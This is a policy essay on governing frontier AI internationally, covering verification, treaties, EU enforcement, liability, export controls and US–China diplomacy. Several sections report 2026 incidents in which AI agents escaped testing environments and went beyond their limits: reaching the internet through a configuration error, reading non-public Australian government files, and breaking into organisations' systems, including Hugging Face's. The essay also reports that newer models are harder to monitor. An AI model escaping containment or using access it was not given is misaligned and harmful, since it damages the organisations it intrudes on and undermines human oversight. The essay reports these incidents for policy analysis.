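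*Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2025, is more optimistic than Ansari. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, even under pessimistic assumptions. But it says that some of these would require major investment in new infrastructure, which narrows its disagreement with Ansari. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology now, so that it is available if governments need an agreement. That seems sensible, since governments can't install reliable technology during a crisis if it hasn't been developed yet.

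### The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency

Norway's prime minister had the IAEA in mind for the institution proposed in the Call for Control, but the comparison holds only in part. The agency's inspectors mainly count uranium and plutonium. For each facility they compare the amount that should be there with the amount they measure:

unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

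The IAEA pays particular attention to amounts of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Inspectors use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits, and take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, the agency sought wider powers to look for activities that states had not declared.

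The same accounting works poorly for model weights because copying a model leaves the original untouched, whereas removing plutonium from a store leaves less behind. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The copy gives off no radiation, and whoever holds it can duplicate it again at almost no cost.

The amount of plutonium needed to make a bomb stays roughly the same, but developers keep finding ways to build AI with dangerous abilities using less computation. Inspectors would therefore have to watch more and smaller facilities over time.

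Chips fit the comparison much better. They are scarce and hard to manufacture, and they can't be copied like a file, so inspectors could keep a balance of them in the same way. They are more like the machines that enrich uranium than the uranium itself, because counting them shows what a state could do, not necessarily what it has done. The IAEA's methods for protecting equipment would also apply. Ansari argues that monitoring hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The draft superintelligence treaty goes further and would require owners to switch off any cluster if inspectors couldn't tell what it was doing. Inspectors would then check that it stayed off.

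The nuclear precedent is less encouraging politically. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The United States and China are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so the IAEA inspects only the facilities they volunteer. An AI agency with the same arrangement would have the least access in the United States and China, where access would matter most.

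### Martin and Kelly's proposal

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the legal site Just Security on 18 November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". They focus on the process a company follows to build and release a model. Regulating this process is promising because an auditor can check whether a company followed a procedure more easily than whether its model is "safe".

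Some possible rules would meet the three conditions better than others:

| Possible rule | Evidence an auditor could examine | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access during training | Network settings, traffic records and escape tests | A mistake introduced between checks |
| Notice before any run above 10²⁶ operations | Chip inventories, electricity records and saved copies of the model | Work divided among hidden sites |
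| Independent testing before internal use | Dated access records and the evaluators' report | Undeclared use of an early version |
| No further training for cyberattacks | Training data, logs and tests of the finished model | Small runs on private machines |

The internet rule shows why verification, reporting and auditing are needed together. An auditor who only read OpenAI's policy would have missed the configuration error that let a model onto the internet in September, but might have found it by testing the settings. If the audit came too late, a mandatory report of the escape would have revealed the error.

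Rules of this kind could also fit different legal systems. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* distinguishes the EU's rights-based regulation, the American market approach that puts innovation first, and a middle way developed by Japan and Canada. These governments could agree on what evidence a developer must produce while each chose its own auditors. They would still need a way to check one another's auditors, especially if one government had an interest in protecting its own companies.

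### Inspecting without exposing secrets

Companies and governments can reasonably object that inspectors might learn too much. A developer's training methods are very valuable to its competitors, and a list of its security weaknesses would help anyone trying to steal its weights. Governments would be even more reluctant to open data centres used for intelligence or military work.

How much a developer or state must reveal depends on what inspectors are checking. A chip count reveals how many chips there are and where, and satellites may already show much of this at a large site. To check what a model learned, inspectors may need its training data and several saved copies of the model. An agreement could start with the less intrusive checks and allow deeper ones only when the results are inconsistent.

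There are also technical ways to answer a question without showing an inspector everything. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical demonstration that a statement about a computation is true, without revealing the private data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares this with several cheaper methods:

- Trusted hardware is fast, but inspectors have to trust its manufacturer.
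- Several providers can run the same computation and resolve any differences. At least one of them has to be honest.
- Fingerprints of a model's internal activity cost little but provide statistical evidence, not proof.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust the hardware, but they still require too much computation for a full frontier training run. Ansari describes an alternative, a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust. The developer would load the relevant records there, an agreed program would check them, and the inspectors would receive only the result. Both sides would have to inspect the cluster very carefully, since a hidden flaw could leak the secrets it was supposed to protect.

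Legal rules can limit what inspectors see and what they do with it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate how inspectors enter a site, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address their concerns in another way. An AI agreement could allow the same, require inspectors to work on machines that never leave the building, and make it a crime for them to disclose what they learn. States could also reject individual inspectors, as they can at the IAEA, provided they couldn't keep rejecting all of them.

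Such rights are useful only if governments are willing to use them. The same convention allows a member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but governments may also fear that accusing another country would damage relations or lead it to demand an inspection of their own sites in return. An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by choosing a few sites at random each year, so that a visit would not imply suspicion.

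## Turning promises into obligations

If an auditor finds that a developer skipped a required test, what happens next depends on what the developer or its home country stands to lose. A treaty binds governments, which have to make their companies comply. Fines, lawsuits and sales bans affect companies directly, and export controls can put pressure on both companies and governments. The EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but had not fined any by early December.

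### Framework conventions and Singapore's proposal

A framework convention sets out aims and general duties and creates a regular meeting of its members. The members then negotiate detailed obligations in separate protocols, and each state decides whether to join them. The UN's climate convention of 1992 set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, but the first binding emission limits came in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took effect only in 2005. The United States joined the convention but never ratified the protocol.

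Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards at the General Assembly on 26 September 2026. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he also said countries may need an institution that sets technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does, and carries out verification, as the IAEA does. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene. He thought it was too late to call for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also called for a common legal framework at the UN, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

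Balakrishnan asked governments only to "explore" a convention, the same verb the leaders used in the Call for Control. A framework convention might suit AI, because governments are closer to agreement on some subjects than on others. They could agree early on a protocol for warning the victims of AI incidents and leave limits on training until later. It could also come closer to meeting Guterres's one-year deadline than a detailed treaty, since it postpones the hardest parts.

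The main risk of leaving obligations to later protocols is that the protocols may never follow. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who research AI law, recommend listing the planned protocols in the convention, with a timetable for negotiating each. They also recommend specifying verification and setting up an institution from the start, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

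The ozone treaties show how much a protocol can add. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to little more than research and cooperation. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited the production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. A country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers, and every UN member has since joined. It helped that industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals, an option with no equivalent for a country asked to slow its AI development.

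Without such pressure, a powerful state can ignore a convention without serious consequences. Treaties bind only the states that consent to them, and many let members leave. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding international treaty on AI exists, but it does not set specific rules for frontier models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The EU, the UK and the United States were among the first to sign, though signing alone does not bind them to the treaty's obligations. States that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights and democratic institutions, and that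 people can seek a remedy when its use violates their rights.

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the same obligations or to address the risks through "other appropriate measures". States don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope. The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

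That last condition could matter for incidents like those of 2026. An agent that searches for non-public health data, as OpenAI's did in Australia, could plausibly interfere with people's privacy. This would be harder to argue for agents that download a software company's code. Even where the convention applies, its members only report to one another on what they have done, and they can't fine a company. So a developer can ignore the convention until its own government passes a law, and a government could probably satisfy the convention with a fairly weak law.

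### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a treaty aimed directly at frontier models. Development could continue on the condition that AI safety institutes did not find the risk unacceptable. The treaty would work in three steps:

1. A developer trains a model above a compute threshold, which the institutes set and revise.
2. Public evaluators with access to the model's inner workings test it at intervals during development. Accredited private firms can audit the developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
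3. If the institutes determine that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the treaty's member states have to make sure that its development pauses.

Cloud companies would also have to identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses. The treaty would ideally cover military and government models as well as commercial ones. Some earlier proposals would let a joint international laboratory build models that nobody else may build, but Scholefield and colleagues allow no such exemption. They do not specify the threshold, and the earlier proposals they review differ ten-thousandfold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

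Testing during development is an advantage over the Call for Control, which asks only for tests before deployment. But the condition for a pause leaves uncertain cases unresolved. Institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet a pause follows only if they determine that it does. An institute that has seen a model succeed in five of ten simulated attacks might be unable to reach either conclusion. AISI has said that current evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Pausing in cases of doubt would give developers a strong reason to produce better evidence, but a cautious institute could then stop nearly all frontier work. If work could continue despite doubt, the treaty would mostly catch models whose danger was already obvious.

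It is also unclear what would happen if a government refused to pause a model built by one of its own companies. Scholefield and colleagues make member states responsible for enforcement but specify no penalty for those that fail. They note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries. An American institute would then probably judge American models, and other members would have to trust its assessment.

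The proposal could not work without the United States and China, and both could stay out without losing much. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that public support may come only after AI has done concrete harm. They consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives to join. They cite a 2022 study that found treaties more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

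### Conditions for entering a market

Countries that buy AI can set conditions without waiting for the countries that build it. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr argued this in an October commentary for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They address middle powers, which have economic or diplomatic weight but do not lead frontier AI development, and name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. These countries would give developers access to their combined markets only if the developers met agreed safety requirements, including testing before deployment and independent audits. The countries could also share testing facilities. LaForge and Orr want them to coordinate their plans before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

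Acting together matters because a developer can walk away from a small market. Suppose a company earns a profit of €50 million a year in each of ten countries, and passing a country's tests costs €200 million a year. These figures are invented:

| Arrangement | Profit at stake | Cost of testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country acts alone | €50 million | €200 million | Leave that country |
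| Ten countries accept one test | €500 million | €200 million | Take the test |
| Ten countries require ten different tests | €500 million | €2 billion | Leave all ten |

A common test can therefore make compliance worthwhile for a company that would otherwise leave, as well as saving evaluators time. But the group's members would have to keep requiring the test, and one might admit an untested model to attract investment. India, Japan and South Korea have also signed the San Francisco Declaration. They would set conditions for companies from the country that leads their supply-chain group and could restrict their access to advanced chips.

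Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more demanding scheme in 2023, in which a new International AI Organisation would certify countries instead of companies or models. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a certified country would have to comply with international standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Companies would also need a licence for large training runs.

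Aviation has a similar arrangement. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether another country's aviation authority meets international safety standards. If the authority doesn't meet them, that country's airlines can't add new services to the United States. This gives even a careful airline a reason to press its government for better oversight. Certifying countries could have the same effect on AI developers, and the international body would mainly have to inspect regulators rather than every model.

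If the United States and China both belonged to such a scheme, almost every other country would find it hard to stay outside. But if the organisation denied either of them a certificate, members would have to restrict trade in the AI products that many of their own companies depend on. They would therefore be under great pressure to find the country compliant anyway.

A ban on selling a model also does not affect a model its developer never meant to sell, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A group of countries could close this gap by making market access depend on how a company runs its research as well as on the product it sells. The EU may soon find out how far its law allows this.

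### What the EU has done with its powers

The European Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can proceed in stages, which draw on Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026):

- It can demand documents and other information, and fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
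- If the information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself.
- It can require the developer to correct a problem.
- It can fine the developer for breaking the rules.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the EU can also cut off a company's access to its market and that the office was taking on 38 more people. So far, the office has mostly asked questions, sending its first formal requests in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about security. A second set, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

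On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but that these did not give the Commission an overall view and that it had learned of some cases from the press. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

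The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

Any case will probably depend on the AI Act's exemption for research before a model reaches the market. Lawyers say this exemption puts testing outside the law's scope (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as use. If the Commission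 lost this argument, it would have little power over the kind of incident that prompted the investigation.

In Anthropic's case, the Commission would also have to decide how far a developer is responsible for its contractor's mistakes. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that Claude reached the internet because of a configuration error at Irregular, an outside firm that Anthropic used for testing, and then got into three organisations' systems, partly by exploiting weak passwords. If developers didn't have to answer for such mistakes at all, they could avoid responsibility by outsourcing their riskiest tests.

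Several civil society groups want the Commission to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market. In an open letter described by Uuk, they also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

### What a fine would cost

The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, 3% comes to

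0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion.

€1.2 billion is more than €15 million, so it is the maximum fine the Commission could impose. The €15 million limit matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with sales of €50 million could in principle face a fine equal to 30% of its sales.

The larger company would take in €1.2 billion in sales in about 11 days. The law bases the fine on turnover from the previous financial year, so if sales had doubled since then, the fine would be 1.5% of current sales. Complying could cost more than the fine. OpenAI's strictest safeguards reportedly added 20% to the computation it needs for development. If the larger company spent €10 billion a year on that computation, similar safeguards would cost it €2 billion, so a company that considered only the fine might decide to pay it.

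Removal from the market is a much greater threat. If the EU accounted for a fifth of the company's sales, the company would lose €8 billion in revenue every year. It would find the EU's rules hard to ignore if it believed the Commission would go that far. It may doubt this, because European businesses would lose a product they rely on and the US government might retaliate. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could increase the tension.

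The EU has far less power over a developer that publishes model weights from abroad and earns nothing in Europe. It could still impose the €15 million fine but might have trouble collecting it. Taking the official product off the market would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

### When a developer leaves

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy information and age checks. In 2024, Meta withheld a new set of Llama models from the EU because it considered European regulation unpredictable. OpenAI could satisfy the Italian authority fairly cheaply, whereas Meta gave its models away and had little direct revenue to lose by staying out of the EU.

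A developer of an expensive frontier model would be in a different position from Meta because it has to recover what it spends on chips and data centres, and a competitor that accepts the rules could take its customers. Leaving would be more tempting if the rules delayed every release by months or required the company to reveal its training methods.

Withdrawal would also leave the country exposed to the model. Criminals abroad could still use it to attack the country's hospitals, and an escaped agent could still break into servers there. Local defenders would lose access to the model, as foreign users of Anthropic's models did in June. A group of countries could reduce this harm by letting vetted cyber defenders keep their access during a dispute. The developer would still lose most of its sales, because these defenders would be a small share of its customers.

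### Liability for harm in another country

Liability takes effect after something has gone wrong, when the victim sues and a court can order the developer to pay for the damage. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to adopt safeguards even if the rules don't mention them, which is useful in a field where rules quickly become outdated.

When an AI model causes harm across a border, the victim first has to find a court with authority over the developer, and the court has to decide which country's law applies. The victim then has to prove what the model did, using records held mostly by the developer. An international agreement could help by settling which court hears such cases and requiring developers to keep and disclose their logs.

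The EU's revised Product Liability Directive solves part of this problem. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product don't have to prove negligence, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. But only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. Neither Hugging Face nor an Australian government agency could have used such a law. An internal research model that never reaches the market would probably fall outside it too.

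Both victims could still try an ordinary lawsuit. American courts generally enforce foreign judgments that award damages, though not foreign fines, so a developer in California couldn't safely ignore an Australian court. But damages for a breach as minor as the Medicare one might be too small to change OpenAI's behaviour. At the other extreme, an attack that disabled hospitals in several countries could cause more damage than a developer could pay for. Liability is therefore most likely to deter harm between these extremes.

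Nuclear liability treaties deal with the largest losses by making the operator of a power plant liable even if it did nothing wrong, and by requiring it to have insurance or other funds to pay claims. In return, countries may limit how much the operator owes. Similar rules for AI would lead insurers to examine developers' security before covering them, though insurers have few past incidents on which to base prices.

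States can also accept liability for what their companies do. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches a spacecraft, or allows a private company to launch one from its territory, must pay for damage on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. If governments owed compensation for attacks by their companies' AI agents, they would have a financial reason to supervise those companies. The United States and China would be the hardest to persuade because they would have the most to pay.

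### Export controls and the lesson of intrusion software

Export controls require a company to obtain a licence before it sends certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Violations can lead to heavy fines and prison sentences, so a company can't easily ignore its own government's controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement binds governments less tightly than these controls bind companies. Through it, about forty countries, including the United States and Russia but not China, coordinate controls on arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses. They agree on a common list by consensus, and each country then applies it through its own law.

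In December 2013, the members added controls on tools for "intrusion software". The term covered software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections in order to extract or change data, or make the machine run someone else's instructions. The members wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments. The controls covered equipment and programs for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

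Defenders use much of the same knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw may write a small program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then send the program to the software's maker in another country. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, security companies warned that researchers might need a licence to send such a program abroad, or even to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague. Hacking contests pay researchers for flaws that software makers can then fix. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of one in Tokyo the same year, citing legal difficulties created by the new controls.

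The Commerce Department abandoned its draft, and the United States went back to the other members. In December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents, a correction that had taken four years. The American rule took effect only in March 2022, with an exception for many legitimate security exports. If correcting a similar mistake in an AI rule also took four years, and AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months held, the length of cyber task that models can complete would double about ten times before the correction.

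A control on "models that can exploit software flaws" would probably repeat that mistake, since defenders rely on the same ability. A better rule would exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the start, name the foreign agencies that keep their access, and expire unless governments renewed it.

Export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models are a narrower measure. In January 2025 the United States announced a licence requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a new administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Such a control can stop a developer from sending its weights to an unsafe data centre abroad, but it does not cover models from countries outside the agreement. The 2025 rule also exempted weights that anyone could download.

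Export controls would put more pressure on states if they covered chips. A country with its own AI developers can do without foreign permission to sell their models, but it would struggle to replace the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. A group of supplier countries could offer both only to states that accept common rules. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would be best placed to do this, though their companies would lose sales and China would have even more reason to build its own supply.

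## Who should make the rules: many states, two states or the companies

Rules for frontier AI could come from a large group of states, from the United States and China, or from the companies. A government can also regulate its own companies and refuse to negotiate with anyone else, which is close to the American position. A process that includes more people is usually slower, but a smaller one may leave out the people who suffer the harm or cause it.

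### The case for many states

In June, an OpenAI agent read non-public files on an Australian government server. Australians had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, and they don't elect the American officials who could have regulated the company. Multilateral rules would give Australians some influence over a risk they already bear.

Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, told a cyber security conference on 15 October that company boardrooms decide on access, deployment and safeguards, and that those decisions affect other countries' economies and security. According to The Straits Times' *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*, he wanted to make sure that "no one pays the price of facing externalities whilst profit is privatised". An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the activity that caused it. He recalled the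 British and Dutch East India Companies, which raised armies and ruled territory, but said he hoped today's technology companies were different.

Common rules would also remove one reason for governments to weaken their own. If one country requires three months of testing and another requires none, a developer can save time by moving its work to the second, and the first may relax its rule to keep the jobs. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, has called for minimum testing standards like those in accounting, with certified auditors. He also argued that countries can't share incident reports through "ad hoc arrangements", according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

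Most countries in a multilateral negotiation would be making rules for developers in other countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. A government without frontier developers has a legitimate interest in safety, but it can vote for an expensive safeguard at almost no cost to itself, so it has little reason to ask whether the safeguard is worth the expense.

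### A model with ten states

Whether two states are enough depends on how the costs and benefits are distributed. Suppose two of ten states host frontier developers. Adopting safeguards costs a host 3 units in delays, extra computation and lost sales. Each host that adopts them gives every state, including itself, a benefit of *b* by reducing attacks and accidents. If both hosts adopt them, each host has a net benefit of 2*b* − 3 and each of the other states has 2*b*.

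If *b* is 1, each host gets 2 − 3 = −1 from a deal, so the hosts have no reason to make one. The other eight states would gain 2 each, or 16 in total, far more than the hosts would lose, so they could pay the hosts to go ahead. If each of the eight contributed 0.5, each host would receive 2 and have a net gain of 1, and each contributor would still gain 1.5.

If *b* is 2, each host gets 4 − 3 = +1, and the two can make a deal without anyone's help.

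| Benefit to each state per adopting host | A host that adopts alone | Each host, if both adopt | Each other state, if both adopt | What gets the hosts to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | +2 | Payment or pressure from the other eight |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | +4 | A deal between the hosts |
| 4 | +1 | +5 | +8 | Self-interest, even without a deal |

More generally, a deal between the two hosts is worthwhile for them only if *b* is above 1.5. For the ten states together, the safeguards are worth their cost if 10*b* is more than 3, or *b* is above 0.3. Between 0.3 and 1.5, the world would benefit from safeguards that the hosts would not agree on by themselves. Below 0.3, the safeguards cost more than they are worth, but the eight other states would still vote for them, so the hosts can fairly ask for more than two votes out of ten.

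A deal between the hosts can also fail when *b* is 2, because a host that secretly dropped its safeguards while the other kept them would get 2 instead of 1. Each host would therefore want a way to check that the other was keeping its safeguards.

Each of the eight states would prefer to let the other seven pay, so somebody, most naturally a multilateral body, would have to set the contributions. Payments would also look unfair, because Kenya would be paying the United States to stop American companies from harming Kenyans. Balakrishnan complained of just this, that outsiders bear costs while companies keep the profit. Pressure, such as conditions for entering a market, would put the cost on the companies instead.

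The result changes if a single holdout can undo everything. Suppose one unguarded model is enough to do the damage, so every state gets 4 if all hosts adopt the safeguards and nothing if any host refuses. If a third state builds its own frontier model and refuses, the two original hosts each lose 3 and nobody gains. If the third state joins, it gains 4 − 3 = 1, and the other nine states gain 30 in total (1 for each of the two original hosts and 4 for each of the remaining seven). The third state has a reason to join, but it could also delay and demand a large part of that 30.

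Each version is true of some risks. If OpenAI isolates its tests properly, its agents won't break into Hugging Face, whatever other developers do. But if one developer publishes the weights of a model with new attack abilities, other developers' safeguards do much less good.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true value of *b*. The model also assumes that governments care only about their own gains and losses. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival would count the rival's savings as its own loss, and so would be even less willing to adopt safeguards alone.

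### What Washington and Beijing can do together

Two governments can reach an agreement more easily than ten. If each had an independent 90% chance of accepting a text, two would both accept it 81% of the time, and ten would all accept it only 35% of the time. The United States and China also have authority over most of the important AI companies, and a deal between them could take effect sooner than one negotiated through the UN.

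The United States and China took a first step after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue. Apart from the name, the two governments agreed on nearly everything. Officials would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

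A channel could help in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim didn't know who was responsible, but its value depends on details the leaders left open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether "incident" covered a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. A company would also have to notice the incident and tell its government in time.

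On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods would be an advance, since China is outside the network of AI safety institutes, but it wouldn't oblige any company to use them.

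Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

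The most specific result came from Bessent the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second promise is much narrower, since it might leave a drone free to choose a minor target. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding extends that agreement but doesn't cover how companies test their models.

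In the same interview, Bessent described an American lead in AI as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The two countries could still cooperate, as rivals have often agreed on ways to avoid accidents, but this competition makes a broad deal unlikely soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

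### The cyber agreement of 2015

The United States and China have made a deal of this kind before. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. They also set up a regular dialogue and a hotline. The deal did not cover ordinary espionage against governments, which probably made it easier to accept. American officials had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies in the weeks before, so Xi also risked sanctions if he refused.

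The evidence on whether the agreement worked is mixed. In June 2016, the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the army and public exposure of Chinese hackers. The United States had also charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014. The agreement may have strengthened a change already under way. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect.

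The improvement didn't last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was breaking the agreement, but acknowledged that attacks had fallen dramatically after it. The next month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over a long hacking campaign against technology companies. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less reason to protect the relationship.

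The 2015 agreement suggests that two rivals can restrain themselves for a few years when a deal is narrow and one of them can threaten a penalty. An AI deal would be harder to monitor. Companies that lost trade secrets could sometimes find the intruders in their own networks, but an outsider can't see whether a developer has skipped a safety test. If relations worsened again, countries that had relied on the deal could do nothing to preserve it.

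### The American objection to international bodies

The Trump administration opposes global rules as well as global regulators. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against international regulation that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He had said in September, when he agreed to the incident channel, that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

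Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, explained the objection in more detail in Singapore, two days before Balakrishnan spoke. He said countries couldn't hand cybersecurity over to international institutions with "slow-moving, bureaucratized deliberation". He said trusted and willing partners should act without waiting for a "lowest common denominator agreement", and each country should be able to defend its own networks.

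He is right that large conferences are slow and that a text acceptable to everyone may require very little. But better defences at home don't solve the whole problem, because the United States is also exposed to models that other countries develop and can't regulate a Chinese laboratory by passing an American law. In the model, the American government would be one of the hosts and would benefit when the other host adopted safeguards.

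Cairncross's alternative is in effect minilateral. His partners would need some assurance that the United States wouldn't cut off their access, as it did for Anthropic's foreign users in June.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House (2026), offers a less ideological explanation of the American position. It argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its companies when it could regulate them itself. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. The American argument would be stronger if Washington had regulated its companies, but the federal government has relied on voluntary promises, and the binding American rules for frontier developers come mainly from a few US states.

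### What companies can promise

Companies have information that no government has, including records of what their agents did and which models they are about to train. They can change a safeguard within hours and adopt a rule before anyone has worked out how to write it into law.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The American public can hold the companies to these commitments, and an auditor may find problems that managers have missed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court, and the companies could abandon it when it becomes expensive. All six companies are American, so the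 accord does not apply to developers in China or France.

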